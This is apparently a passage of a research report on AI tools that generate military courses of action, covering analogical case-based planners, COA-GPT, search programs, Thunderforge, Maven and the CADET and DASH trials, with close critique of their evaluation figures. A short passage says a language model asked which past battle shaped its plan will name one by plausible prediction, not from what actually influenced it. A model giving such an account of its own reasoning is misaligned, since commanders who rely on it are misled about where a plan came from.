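In the demonstration, a second battalion, Bravo, sees an enemy unit trying to escape. Bravo's commander has heard what happened to Alpha and asks the program what the enemy might be doing. SME matches the two sketches, and one of its inferences is an enemy task directed at Bravo. The program runs SME again to bring over the rest of that task: an attacker, a starting place, a path, and the explanation of why the ambush had worked. The explanation is that the attacker was concealed and could reach a point on its victim's route.

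The program now finds actual places that fit this description. It draws the region that each unit on Bravo's side can see and merges these regions into one area, V. It then removes places where no unit can be, such as lakes, from the whole sketch and calls the remainder W. The enemy could be hiding anywhere in W − V. For each region in W − V, the program looks for a route to Bravo's path, treating forests and mountains as closed to armoured vehicles and swamps as slow. On this map it found two possible hiding places and drew both.

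The result is a specific warning that an officer can act on, for instance by sending someone to look behind the ridge. But Forbus and colleagues checked only the geometry, not relative combat power, so the program would warn of an ambush even by a force too weak to carry one out. They also gave the program the right precedent, though identifying which past battle to worry about is much of the staff's work.

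### Proposing tasks in tactical decision games

The next program, described by Hinrichs, Dunham and Forbus in *Analogical Learning in Tactical Decision Games*, searched for its own precedents. The paper went online in August 2021, but the experiments probably date from the mid-2000s. In *Companion Cognitive Systems*, a project plan from May 2004, Forbus and Hinrichs scheduled the first learning experiments for that autumn, and by 2008 Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs were referring to the group's "early work" on these games.

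A tactical decision game is a paper exercise for officers, with a page or two of text and a sketch map showing the terrain and what is known of the forces. The project took its games from the *Marine Corps Gazette*, with several solutions to each. Forbus and Hinrichs had planned to give advice on the enemy's intentions and on the risks and opportunities, and said that they were not trying to solve the games. The program that followed did propose solutions, in the form of military tasks. Each task is a single assignment, such as a given unit seizing a given city, and forms only part of a COA. A staff would have to add the timing and coordination.

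HICAP scored its cases on a few questions, but a tactical decision game typically contains many details, some of which matter much more than others. Matching every case in full would be slow, so the program retrieved cases in two stages, using a method called MAC/FAC. A fast filter first compared what the descriptions contained, without working out which parts corresponded. SME then fully mapped only the most promising cases.

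The filter saves time, but it means that most stored cases are never compared by their relations, which is the point of the method. If the best precedent looks unlike the present situation, as the town ambush looks unlike the mountain one, the filter may discard it. The designers accepted this partly because people behave the same way. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to argue a point by analogy and had seen popular films, such as *Jurassic Park*, that contained a suitable analogy. When the new scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% retrieved and used it, compared with 30% when only the relations matched. Experts are better than novices at recalling cases by their relations.

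The filter is a reasonable model of human memory but a less attractive aid to a staff, because officers can usually find the obvious precedent themselves and would gain most from one that had not occurred to them. Forbus, Usher and Chapman wanted the software to treat situations as similar when its users would, and expected this to make users trust its conclusions more. They may be right about trust, but if the program has copied the officer's sense of resemblance, its agreement with the officer is weak evidence that the resemblance matters.

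Once it had a precedent, the program transferred the expert's task to the new map. For example, the expert might have ordered a mechanised company to seize a crossroads north of a river before the enemy arrived. The correspondences identified which unit on the new map should act and what it should act on. If they didn't identify an exact place, the program collected the conditions that the place had to satisfy in the old case and looked for somewhere on the new map that met them all. An officer then saw an order written for the new terrain, without the old map coordinates.

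### Testing the program

The project plan called for measuring how much learned cases improved the program's performance over a series of problems, and how well they worked on problems set aside for testing. Hinrichs and colleagues report that accumulating examples was enough to improve performance, although the program had only a weak theory of tactics.

A larger case base plausibly helps, because it is more likely to contain a good precedent. It is also more likely to contain a misleading one, so the gain depends on how well the system retrieves relevant cases.

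Performance on such a game is hard to score. One method is to check whether the program chose the same kind of task as an expert for a similar unit and place. But nobody fights the battle in a paper exercise, so a plan could score well even if it would have lost. A low score is equally hard to interpret because, as Forbus and Hinrichs themselves pointed out, several answers to a game are typically reasonable, depending on what one assumes about the enemy. If the expert assumed that the enemy was retreating and attacked at once, a sound plan to wait for reinforcements would score badly. HICAP's simulator trial covered only one small decision, but it did measure an outcome, the number of evacuees who survived. Comparing a program's tasks with all the published solutions to a game, instead of one, would make the score somewhat less arbitrary.

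### How analogies can go wrong

Hinrichs and colleagues had problems with learning in this domain, and their remedies included partition constraints and incremental remapping. The way SME works suggests that such remedies have to prevent errors like assigning a wood the task of seizing a city, which a purely structural match could produce.

SME could make the absurd error of matching a wood to a tank company, because it matches relations, and being a wood is an attribute. A wood can lie north of a river and close to a city, just as the tank company did in the precedent. Partition constraints can prevent this error by sorting things into classes and allowing correspondences only within a class. This requires the type of each mark on the map, which the user supplies while drawing. Somebody must still decide how broad the classes should be. If "terrain" is one class, a mountain range can still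 correspond to a block of flats, but if mountains may match only mountains, the program will miss the ambush in the town.

Matching could also produce a plan that gives orders to a force that does not exist. This may happen when the precedent includes a unit with no counterpart on the new map and the candidate inferences assume one. The same kind of inference was useful to Bravo's commander, because the program rightly suggested that there might be an enemy division behind the ridge, although nobody had seen one. A possible unseen enemy is worth checking for, but a staff already knows which units it commands, so the program must treat its list of friendly forces as complete and its list of enemy forces as incomplete. It must also require a real unit to carry out each task. Hinrichs and colleagues used incremental remapping to make the program more robust. Reworking the first match could allow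 a unit that is actually present to fill the empty role.

A precedent may also fit only if the two sides swap places. An enemy defending a river against friendly troops has much the same structure as friendly troops defending it against the enemy, and a matcher without information about allegiance may rank the reversed version higher. Matching friendly forces only to friendly forces, and enemy to enemy, prevents this, but requires the program to record which side each force belongs to. The constraint also rules out the match needed by a commander who wants to do to the enemy what Berserker did to Alpha. The right setting depends on whether the user is looking for a threat or a plan, so the program would need that information too.

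Each repair thus supplies ordinary military knowledge that the structural match lacks: what can act, what exists and who is on whose side. The same research group had a related difficulty in physics. Forbus, Klenk and Hinrichs report that a program solving examination problems by analogy with worked examples improved by 63.8% on average in an external evaluation. Most of its failures came from faulty problem descriptions and some strategies specific to physics, and the improvement reached 98.5% after the team fixed these. The team could see what needed fixing because physics problems have correct answers. In a military plan, an absurd error such as a wood seizing a city is easy to spot, but sending a company to the wrong side of a hill, because the old case never recorded why its hill mattered, may look sensible.

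### Later work

The group next worked on a strategy game. In *Analogical Learning in a Turn-Based Strategy Game* (2007), Hinrichs and Forbus used structural analogy to improve food production and let the program build its case base by experiment. This avoids the shortage of cases, but only where a failed experiment does no harm.

Later papers returned to combat and relied less on single precedents. *Operationalizing Tactical Representations* (Hinrichs and Forbus, 2021) gives an autonomous agent general tactics as background knowledge, so it does not have to reason from cases alone. *Qualitative Event Perception* combines SME and MAC/FAC with a program that generalises from examples, to learn combat in a strategy game. An earlier generaliser from the same group merged a new example into an existing general description if the match score passed a threshold, and recorded how often each fact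 had occurred. After ten ambushes, such a description might show that the attacker was hidden in all ten and behind a mountain in only three.

A merged case is closer to the sense of a typical case that Klein's fire commanders seemed to have. It also makes a plan less dependent on the peculiarities of one battle. But the program needs several examples of the same kind of operation before it can merge them, and a small case base is unlikely to contain ten ambushes.

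## Recommendations from language models, search and simulation

Many current COA generators do not retrieve a named past case. An officer who asks one for an evacuation plan gets a plan, but no record of a past evacuation, such as Operation Eastern Exit, to read alongside it. Past operations still shape the plan, whether through the text used to train a language model, a few lines of doctrine in the model's instructions, or a table of average losses in old battles. A commander can inspect only some of these sources.

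### How the past gets into a language model's plan

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, which may include field manuals, campaign histories, memoirs and war novels. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings, and accounts of battles affect the same settings as all the other text. The model does not store a separate record of each battle, so a commander cannot look up which ones led it to suggest a flank attack.

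When asked which past battle its plan is based on, a language model will usually name one, but it produces that answer the same way it produced the plan, by predicting plausible text. The battle may be real, and even a good comparison, without having influenced the plan.

Past material can also appear in the prompt, the text the software sends to the model with each request. A designer might include a page of doctrine or a sample plan, and the model will tend to follow the sample's format and perhaps its tactics. An officer can read the prompt if the software displays it.

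Some systems also look up documents for each request. The software splits a library of manuals and after-action reports into passages, finds those closest to the present task, and copies them into the prompt. A common way to find them is text embedding. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings should get similar lists. The program can compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

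cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To get a · b, the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in a. A score of 1 means that the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Here is an invented example with lists of only three numbers:

| Text | Embedding | Similarity to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task: hold the bridge until the reserve has crossed, then continue the attack | (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) | |
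| Passage A: hold the bridge until the rear guard has crossed, then destroy it | (0.8, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.99 |
| Passage B: keep the ferry open so that fresh troops can pass through and press on | (0.3, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.78 |

Passage A shares most of its words with the task but describes a retreat. Passage B uses different words but describes the same problem as the task, which is getting fresh troops over a river to keep an attack going. The program puts passage A into the prompt, and the model may then propose blowing up a bridge that the attacking force will need for its supplies.

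Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a good embedding model might well tell these two passages apart. But no single number stands for anything an officer could name, such as enemy posture, so nobody can double the weight given to posture as they could in a feature-by-feature score. A designer can instead label each passage as attack, defence or withdrawal and search only those with the right label. Splitting the documents is also risky, because the sentence that records an operation's failure may end up in a passage that the program does not retrieve.

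Retrieved passages are easier to check than training data because the software can display them next to the plan. An officer who reads passage A will see at once that it concerns a retreat. But the display shows only that the model received the passage, which may not have influenced the plan.

### COA-GPT, from intent to revised plan

The US Army Research Laboratory's planning program relies on training data and a prompt. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, describe a version built on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from the company OpenAI, with no document retrieval. It works as follows:

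1. The staff enter the commander's intent. In the test, this was to cross a river from west to east by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The staff also enter the location of the bridges and the type and position of every unit on both sides.
2. The program combines this with standing instructions. These tell the model to assist a commander, give it a template to fill in, and list the two orders it may issue: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit.
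3. The model drafts one or more COAs. Each has a name, a short account of why it should work, and one order for every friendly unit. The program draws the plan on a map.
4. The officer types what should change, and the model writes a new version. This can go on until the commander approves the plan.
5. The program runs the approved plan in a simulator several times and reports the results.

The prompt contains only a few sentences of doctrine, which list six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive tasks but do not explain when a flank attack is better than a frontal one. Any judgement about that has to come from the model's training data, which the commander cannot inspect.

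In the prompt's sample plan, the order for an aviation unit mistakenly carries an infantry unit's identification number. Anyone who reads the prompt can find and correct this error, but a similar one in the training data would be almost impossible to locate.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the program in a modified version of StarCraft II, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. They generated five plans with each version of the program and ran each plan ten times. Without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error. After feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score.

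COA-GPT's plans also lost more friendly units than any other method. A plan could still do well under the scoring, which gave a side ten points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and ten for each enemy unit destroyed, and took away ten for each of its own units destroyed. A unit that crossed, destroyed one enemy unit and was then destroyed still earned a net ten points, though a commander might consider that a poor exchange. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that losses were high because each unit kept its first order for the whole battle, while the human and the other programs could react. That is plausible, but they did not test it by letting COA-GPT issue new orders during the battle.

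The feedback in the test was scripted. The first message told the model to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second told it to put only the scout on one of the bridges, split the remaining ground units into two groups and send them towards the two enemy artillery units. These messages already contained most of a plan, so the improvement is stronger evidence that the model can follow instructions than that it can plan. The enemy mostly held fixed positions, and the human expert played the game in real time with a mouse and keyboard. No human staff wrote a plan for comparison, though staffs have since done so in US Air Force trials.

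The laboratory took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels of command can now express their intent by drawing on a shared map. An arrow leaves less room for misunderstanding than a phrase like "secure the northern bridge". Researchers can also replace parts of the system without rebuilding the rest.

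The U.S. Army calls COA-GPT an experimental testbed and gives no results from the exercise, so soldiers' use of the program at Fort Irwin is not evidence that it improved their plans. The Army says the program combines generative AI with military expertise and doctrine, but does not say which model it uses or how the doctrine reaches that model.

### Searching thousands of arrangements

A search program generates many possible plans, estimates how each would turn out, and uses the better ones to generate more. It doesn't need to be trained on written accounts of battles, but past cases influence its recommendations through the estimates of outcomes.

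*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program, developed at the Swedish Defence Research Agency. It selects positions for a mechanised battalion's platoons to stop an enemy advancing across Rådmansö, a coastal area near the town of Norrtälje. The map has 14 boxes where the two sides might fight. With 16 different platoons, there are 14^16, or about 2 × 10^18, possible arrangements, far too many to test.

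The program therefore starts with 256 arrangements, chosen by a statistical method that spreads them across the possibilities, and scores them all. To generate about 40% of new arrangements, it picks one of the 256 at random, with the best 256 times as likely to be picked as the worst. It then moves one platoon in that arrangement to another box, most likely a nearby one. For most of the others, it takes two existing arrangements and gives each platoon its box from one or the other with equal probability.

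Suppose the program has just moved an infantry platoon from box 11 to box 12, making the friendly (blue) force there as strong as the enemy (red) force that will attack it. Strength is measured by combat value, which depends on the type of unit. A standard mechanised battalion counts as 1 and each of its platoons as a sixteenth. Blue has had time to prepare, so the program uses the table row for a deliberate defence against a deliberate attack. At equal strength, the defender loses 15% and the attacker 40%.

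Blue now has 85% of its strength left and red 60%, so blue is about 1.4 times as strong. The program interpolates between the table's entries for ratios of 1:1 and 2:1, which gives further losses of about 13% of blue's remaining strength and 50% of red's. That brings red down to 30% of its original strength, the point at which the program removes a force from the battle, so blue wins with 74% of its original strength left.

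When all the fights are over, the program scores the arrangement:

X = 1.1 × (red combat value left) − 0.2 × (blue combat value left)

A lower score is better. If each side had started with a combat value of 0.3 and this had been the only fight, X would be −0.2 × 0.222, or about −0.04. If red had instead destroyed blue and kept half its strength, X would be 1.1 × 0.15, or about 0.17. The program adds the new arrangement to the 256 and discards the worst of the 257.

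The program repeats this until 17 rounds in a row add nothing new to the best 40. With ten platoons, it scores about 4,500 arrangements in seven to eight minutes on twelve processor cores. Whenever blue wins a fight, the program tries different next moves for the surviving platoons and continues with the best.

The loss table comes from the US Army's school at Fort Leavenworth, and Schubert and colleagues say its figures are based on historical data. A second table, based on the work of the military historian Trevor Dupuy, gives the speed of an advance, which determines how long each fight lasts. An armoured force attacking a prepared defence at about equal strength advances 2 km a day, so a fight in a box 2 km across lasts a day. The enemy's red platoons follow routes that the agency recorded in a simulation in 2003.

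A commander can read every number that goes into the score, though not the battles behind the numbers, and this can reveal likely errors. According to the table, when blue defends with twice the attacker's strength, blue loses 10% and red 65%. When red defends with twice the attacker's strength, each side loses 20%. These are the same fight with the colours swapped, and the attacker's losses match at every other ratio in these two rows, so one of the entries is probably wrong. Using 20% for both sides in the example above would leave blue with about 57% of its strength instead of 74%.

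The program also ignores terrain and weather, and red keeps to its routes whatever blue does. In the test, seven blue platoons with a total combat value of about 0.45 were enough to stop 16 red ones with a total of about 0.77. An enemy that noticed where blue was waiting might go round it or attack with all its platoons at once, and the seven platoons might then lose.

An officer offered only the best-scoring plan can accept or reject it but can apply little expertise, and Schubert and colleagues worried that this might lead some officers to ignore the system. Their program therefore groups similar arrangements and displays the best of each group. With seven platoons it found 51 groups, of which only two contained a winning arrangement. The display shows a commander how few ways there are to win with this force, which a single recommendation would not show.

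### A design that combines the methods

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes using different techniques for different planning steps. Park, Shim and Kim work at South Korea's defence ministry, a university and the country's defence research agency. The paper presents a system design and does not test a fielded system.

The design starts with the order from higher headquarters. A language model extracts the tasks the order states, such as securing a hill, and infers those it implies, such as opening the road to that hill. Other programs analyse maps, weather, images and reports.

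The system then estimates where the enemy is. It begins with a template from enemy doctrine, which might place command posts on high ground along the main line of attack and artillery on the far side of a ridge. It adjusts the template to the real terrain, adds the units that observers have seen, and uses a generative model to estimate the positions of the rest. The map shows observed units with solid lines and estimated ones with dashed lines.

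Next, the system generates several friendly COAs and plays each against the enemy's most likely COA in a simulated wargame. The designers want to train the wargame's model on historical combat data, doctrine and the COAs that officers judged best in tactical discussions. The system then recommends a plan based on its probability of success, its expected losses and the reliability of the estimate, and explains how it arrived at these.

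The system thus draws on the past at least twice, through the enemy's doctrine and through the wargame's training material. The dashed lines make the doctrine fairly easy to inspect. The training material is harder to inspect, because a commander who sees a 70% chance of success cannot tell which old battles or whose opinions produced that figure. Park, Shim and Kim ask for explanations at every stage, which is partly why they prefer separate stages to a single model. But an explanation of how a plan fared in the wargame would not show that the wargame resembles war.

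Errors can also pass from one stage to the next. If the generative model puts a missing enemy company on the wrong ridge, the wargame will test every plan against that wrong position, and all the success rates will be inaccurate. Playing only against the most likely enemy COA adds another risk, because the plan that does best against it may fail worst against a less likely attack.

Park, Shim and Kim claim that current AI can generate "all possible" courses of action once it has data on routes, enemy positions and friendly forces. This is hard to believe, since even the Swedish figures of 16 platoons and 14 boxes allow more arrangements than any program could list. Park, Shim and Kim leave validation to future work. They mention a case-based system for command training in their review of earlier research, but their own design has no step that retrieves a named case.

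### What Thunderforge and Maven are built to do

Thunderforge is an American project to build planning software for Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the military headquarters for those regions. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, gave the company Scale AI a prototype contract in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) lists the military's requirements for the software, which were to summarise large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, wargame COAs automatically and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. According to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, are also intended to refine proposed COAs.

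Officials have described some use in exercises. In May 2025, Indo-Pacific Command's Bob Stephenson said the command was using a large language model "now for courses-of-action assessment", according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). He described Thunderforge as part of the next phase. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, quoting IEEE Spectrum, reports that the command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise that June. The project's agents point out weaknesses in war plans that human planners may have missed, so at this stage they were closer to the critics in MICCA than to a program that writes the plan.

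Agents that test COAs in thousands of simulations overnight were still an aim in January 2026. *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, published that month on Scale AI's website, states that agents "will be designed" to do this (Tadross and Jonker, 2026).

By autumn 2026 Scale AI was making a stronger claim in a sponsored page titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in Breaking Defense, reports a narrower result. A "leading defense research organization" found that planning teams completed mission analysis, the step before COA development, 36% faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. Faster mission analysis is useful, but it does not show that the system proposes better plans or that planning as a whole takes less time. *Media Monitor* does not name the organisation, so the result is hard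 to check.

It is unclear how far Thunderforge relies on past operations. Defense One describes the idea as using a language model to analyse past behaviour, but does not say whose behaviour, or whether a planner can see the records that led to a recommendation.

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, combines information from many sources for American commands. The Mack Institute lists a five-year contract for Project Maven worth $480 million. CSET's *Coalition Operations*, published in September 2026, reports that commands across the US military now use the system. It examines four uses with allies: a shared picture of the battlefield, targeting decisions, clearing information for release to partners, and translation. Generating courses of action is not among them, though a study of coalitions might not cover everything the system does.

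Palantir's demonstrations of a related product, its Artificial Intelligence Platform, do include COA generation. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes one in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity and the analyst asks a chatbot for COAs. The chatbot offers an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team, and the analyst can send these to a commander for approval. After someone chooses an option, the software plots routes and assigns jamming equipment. The demonstration shows only what the product can do on prepared material, not that officers using Maven choose COAs this way. The Pentagon has not said exactly how it uses its AI tools in war, according to CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*.

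### Comparing the types

| Type | What an officer can trace | Effort to update | Dependence on past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-based system | The named case and, if displayed, its score and weights | Add or correct a case, then check how it affects retrieval | Needs a recorded case close enough to adapt |
| Language model without retrieval | The prompt, but not the training data | Editing the prompt is quick; retraining the model is a large job | Relies on whatever its developers collected |
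| Language model with retrieval | The prompt and the retrieved passages | Add or remove documents | Relies on the training data and on the library |
| Search with field-manual tables | Every number in the score, but not the battles behind the tables | Change a table entry and run the search again | Needs no similar case, but relies on averages from old battles |
| Combined design | The output of each stage, if each stage explains it | Several models to update and test together | Needs doctrine, enemy templates and combat data |

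A case-based system and a search program are both traceable, but in different ways. The evacuation planner can show an officer what happened in Mogadishu, including the evacuee who brought a weapon aboard a helicopter. A past case like this is easier to question than a calculation, because the officer can ask whether the current city has an airport or whether the gunmen there have missiles. The Swedish program has no past case to show, but it can show why one arrangement scored better than another. Its calculation is easier to test, because anyone can change a number and run it again.

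The learning systems differ greatly in how much effort they take to update. The strongest trial-and-error program that Goecks and Waytowich used for comparison needed 112,000 simulated battles to learn one scenario, and a change of terrain or forces could mean training it again. COA-GPT takes a new map and list of units as text, but it depends on a model that someone else owns. When the US government banned the AI company Anthropic's tools in 2026, Indo-Pacific Command had to work faster to become "model-neutral", as Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026) reports. A new supplier's model comes with different training data, so it may produce a different plan from the same intent and doctrine.

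Search depends least on any single precedent, because it can score an arrangement that no commander has tried, but it does depend on which types of unit are in its tables. The Swedish program's tables give combat values for 86 types of unit, none of them a drone unit, and its table of advance rates has a column for horse cavalry. Someone who wanted to add drones would first have to assign them a combat value, and would notice the lack of data. A language model will write a confidently worded plan for a drone company without that step, and an officer reading it cannot tell whether the tactics come from reports of real fighting or from a magazine article about the future of war.

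## Tests of machine-made courses of action against human staffs

When a commander cannot trace a plan to its origins, tests of similar plans become the main reason to trust it or not. Such tests can measure four things:

- Speed: how long it takes to produce a plan.
- Number of options: how many plans come out.
- Viability: the share of plans that evaluators judge a force could carry out with the forces, time and conditions given.
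- Success against an opponent who reacts: what happens when the plan meets an enemy, real or simulated, who can respond to it.

A program could score very well on the first two measures by printing the same evacuation plan every second with a new departure time. A viable plan can also lose. For example, a brigade may be able to attack across the only bridge, but the enemy may be waiting there because it is the only crossing.

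### CADET and its blind judges

The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET), a program funded mainly by the US Army, starts from a course of action that a commander has already sketched and works out the details. These can run to 500 actions, with their timing, routes, supplies and expected losses. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of these detailed plans, done in about 2002.

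The researchers took five scenarios from Army exercises, all brigade-sized attacks, along with the plans the staffs had made. CADET made its own plans from the same sketches, and a retired officer corrected 2% to 3% of the entries. The researchers also made a disguised copy of each plan, giving the staffs' plans a uniform, machine-like style and adding spelling mistakes to CADET's. Nine judges, mostly serving colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four plans from four different scenarios without knowing who or what had produced them.

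CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' 4.4 on a scale where 5 meant typical quality at the time. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that CADET won two scenarios, lost two and drew one. The staffs needed about 16 person-hours per plan, while CADET and its editor needed about 0.4. Kott and colleagues round this factor of 40 up to "almost two orders of magnitude". Their comparison leaves out the time it took to enter the sketch.

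Nine judges graded four plans each, giving only 36 grades, and these varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 2. If half the grades went to each side, CADET's true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 points below the staffs' to 1.1 above. The test found no difference but could have missed a fairly large one. How the plans looked may have affected the grades more than who made them. The staffs' plans averaged 3.9 in their original form, and the other reported averages imply about 5 for the tidied copies, although that gap could also be due to chance.

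Both sets of plans were also based on the same human idea of how to fight the battle, so the test compared how well a staff and a program filled in a COA, but not how well either could think of one.

In a second trial, at Fort Leavenworth, one team of eight officers planned by hand and another used CADET with other aids. The experimenters worried that the software would make plans formulaic and easy for an enemy to predict. Kott and colleagues report that the aided team finished much faster with plans of comparable quality, and that the comparison dispelled the worry. However, the reported comparison did not include an enemy trying to predict either team's plan. With only one team using each method, the software's effect also can't be separated from differences between the teams' members.

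### DASH-1: deciding what could be done

The US Air Force began a series of trials in 2025 called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software developers get about two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The official accounts come from Deb Henley, who works in public affairs for the Air Force's 505th Command and Control Wing.

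The first trial took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, with American and Canadian battle managers, four industry teams and one team of Air Force programmers. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, explains that the tools had to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield were possible, permissible and desirable, such as refuelling an aircraft or rescuing a downed crew. This step comes before a COA in the planning sequence because it identifies what might be done, but not who would do it or how.

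The battle managers first played a scenario without the tools, then a similar one with them. Their average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people alone had and produced three times as many valid solutions, so the number of valid solutions per problem rose by less than 50%. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the programme, said the machines' errors were "on par with human error".

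The unaided run always came first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Starting half the crews with the tools would have shown how much. An assessment team compared the two runs, but Henley does not give the team's scoring rules or the number of decisions.

### DASH-2: matching weapons to targets

In July 2025 seven teams, six of them from companies, built tools for choosing the best available weapon system to destroy a given target. Officials call the tools' outputs courses of action (COAs), but these are much narrower than a staff's plan for an operation. Battle managers worked through 45-minute simulated runs, often with the developers beside them taking their suggestions.

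Major General Robert Claude gave the best-known figures to reporters that September. The staff produced three COAs in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) turned these into a factor of 400:

- Software: 10 COAs / 8 seconds = 1.25 COAs per second.
- Staff: 3 COAs / 960 seconds = 1 COA every 320 seconds.
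- Ratio: 1.25 × 320 = 400.

The figure of 400 is the product of two of the four measures. The software answered 120 times sooner (960 / 8) and gave 3.33 times as many options (10 / 3). A commander waiting for a set of options would notice the 120-fold speedup. The calculation also counts every course of action, including any that would fail.

Other officials gave different figures. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the programme, described recommendations as "sixteen-fold faster" in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, and one battle manager said the process took about ten minutes without the software. Nobody explained when the timing started and stopped in each case. The factor of 16 would be easier to understand if it included the time a person took to read the software's list and choose from it, but Ohlund did not say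 that it did.

He also reported that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reading all 6,000 at five seconds each would take more than eight hours. In practice the commander depends on the software's ranking, so the quality of the top few solutions matters far more than the total number. The extra options did help when they included a useful one that people might overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of sending a reconnaissance aircraft to investigate something, when a satellite might do it without putting a crew in danger.

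Accounts of the software's accuracy seem to conflict. Claude said that its COAs "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a target under cloud. The weapon might be available, in range and powerful enough, but still unable to find the target. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy "on par with human performance".

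Both can be right, because software that errs at the same rate as people still produces more bad plans if it produces more plans. If 70% of the COAs on each side are sound, about one of the staff's three will be bad, compared with about three of the software's ten. The errors may also differ in kind, since an experienced planner would probably think of the clouds but might misremember a missile's range. Even at equal error rates, one kind of error may be harder to spot than the other, which bears on why people follow wrong advice.

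The 70% has some basis. It is roughly the share of recommendations from one company's tool that were valid. Officials estimated after the trial that a single change to the algorithm would have raised that share above 90%. The change might work as well as they expected, but the 90% is not a test result.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

The third trial, in September 2025, came closest to testing COAs in the usual sense. British personnel joined the Americans and Canadians, and seven teams again supplied the software. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Solutions had to account for routes, fuel, timing, risk and supporting forces.

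Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action met that standard.

The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% describes human output in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results tends to overstate how good it is. If seven equally good tools each produced sound plans 80% of the time, and evaluators judged 20 plans from each, the top score would average about 91% by luck alone. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 97% and 48%, but the best tool would probably score somewhat lower in a rerun. It would be fairer to compare the average tool with the average crew, or the best tool with the best crew, but Henley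 gives neither comparison.

The human planners were also working outside their training, as Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had an hour, were deliberately put under stress, and worked with unclassified substitutes for the weapons data they normally use.

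Both sides had received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how likely each weapon was to defeat a given target. People forgot or misremembered the material under pressure, but the best software did not, so part of the 49-point gap may reflect memory more than planning. A third group of staff who could search the documents as they worked would have helped to separate the two. The winning company had also reorganised the spreadsheets and rewritten the text so that its software could use them. The sub-minute time excludes this human planning work, much as CADET's timing excluded the entry of the sketch.

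This makes the result a plausible guide to how a hurried crew would compare with the software on an unfamiliar problem with well-prepared data, but a poor guide to how an experienced staff would compare on a familiar one. Staffs face unfamiliar problems in war, so the scenario was not unfair, but a company will not always have time to prepare the data during a war.

The Air Force itself judged the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the evaluators scored, what made a plan viable, how often evaluators disagreed or whether they knew which plans came from software. In the CADET test, the judges did not know which plans came from software, and Kott and colleagues published their questions and the spread of the grades. Without similar details about the Air Force trial, outsiders can neither calculate a margin of error for the 97% nor repeat the trial.

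Weather played a part in DASH-3 only when human controllers announced its effects, such as a closed airfield. The error with the infrared sensor under cloud involved weather, so the high score does not show that the developers had fixed that weakness. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations (false statements that language models sometimes produce), but he said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

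Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News in *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together will outperform either working alone. The 97% and 48% figures do not test that prediction, because they describe software plans and human plans separately. It would help to know how often people chose viable plans after seeing the software's, but that figure is missing.

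### The trials of 2026

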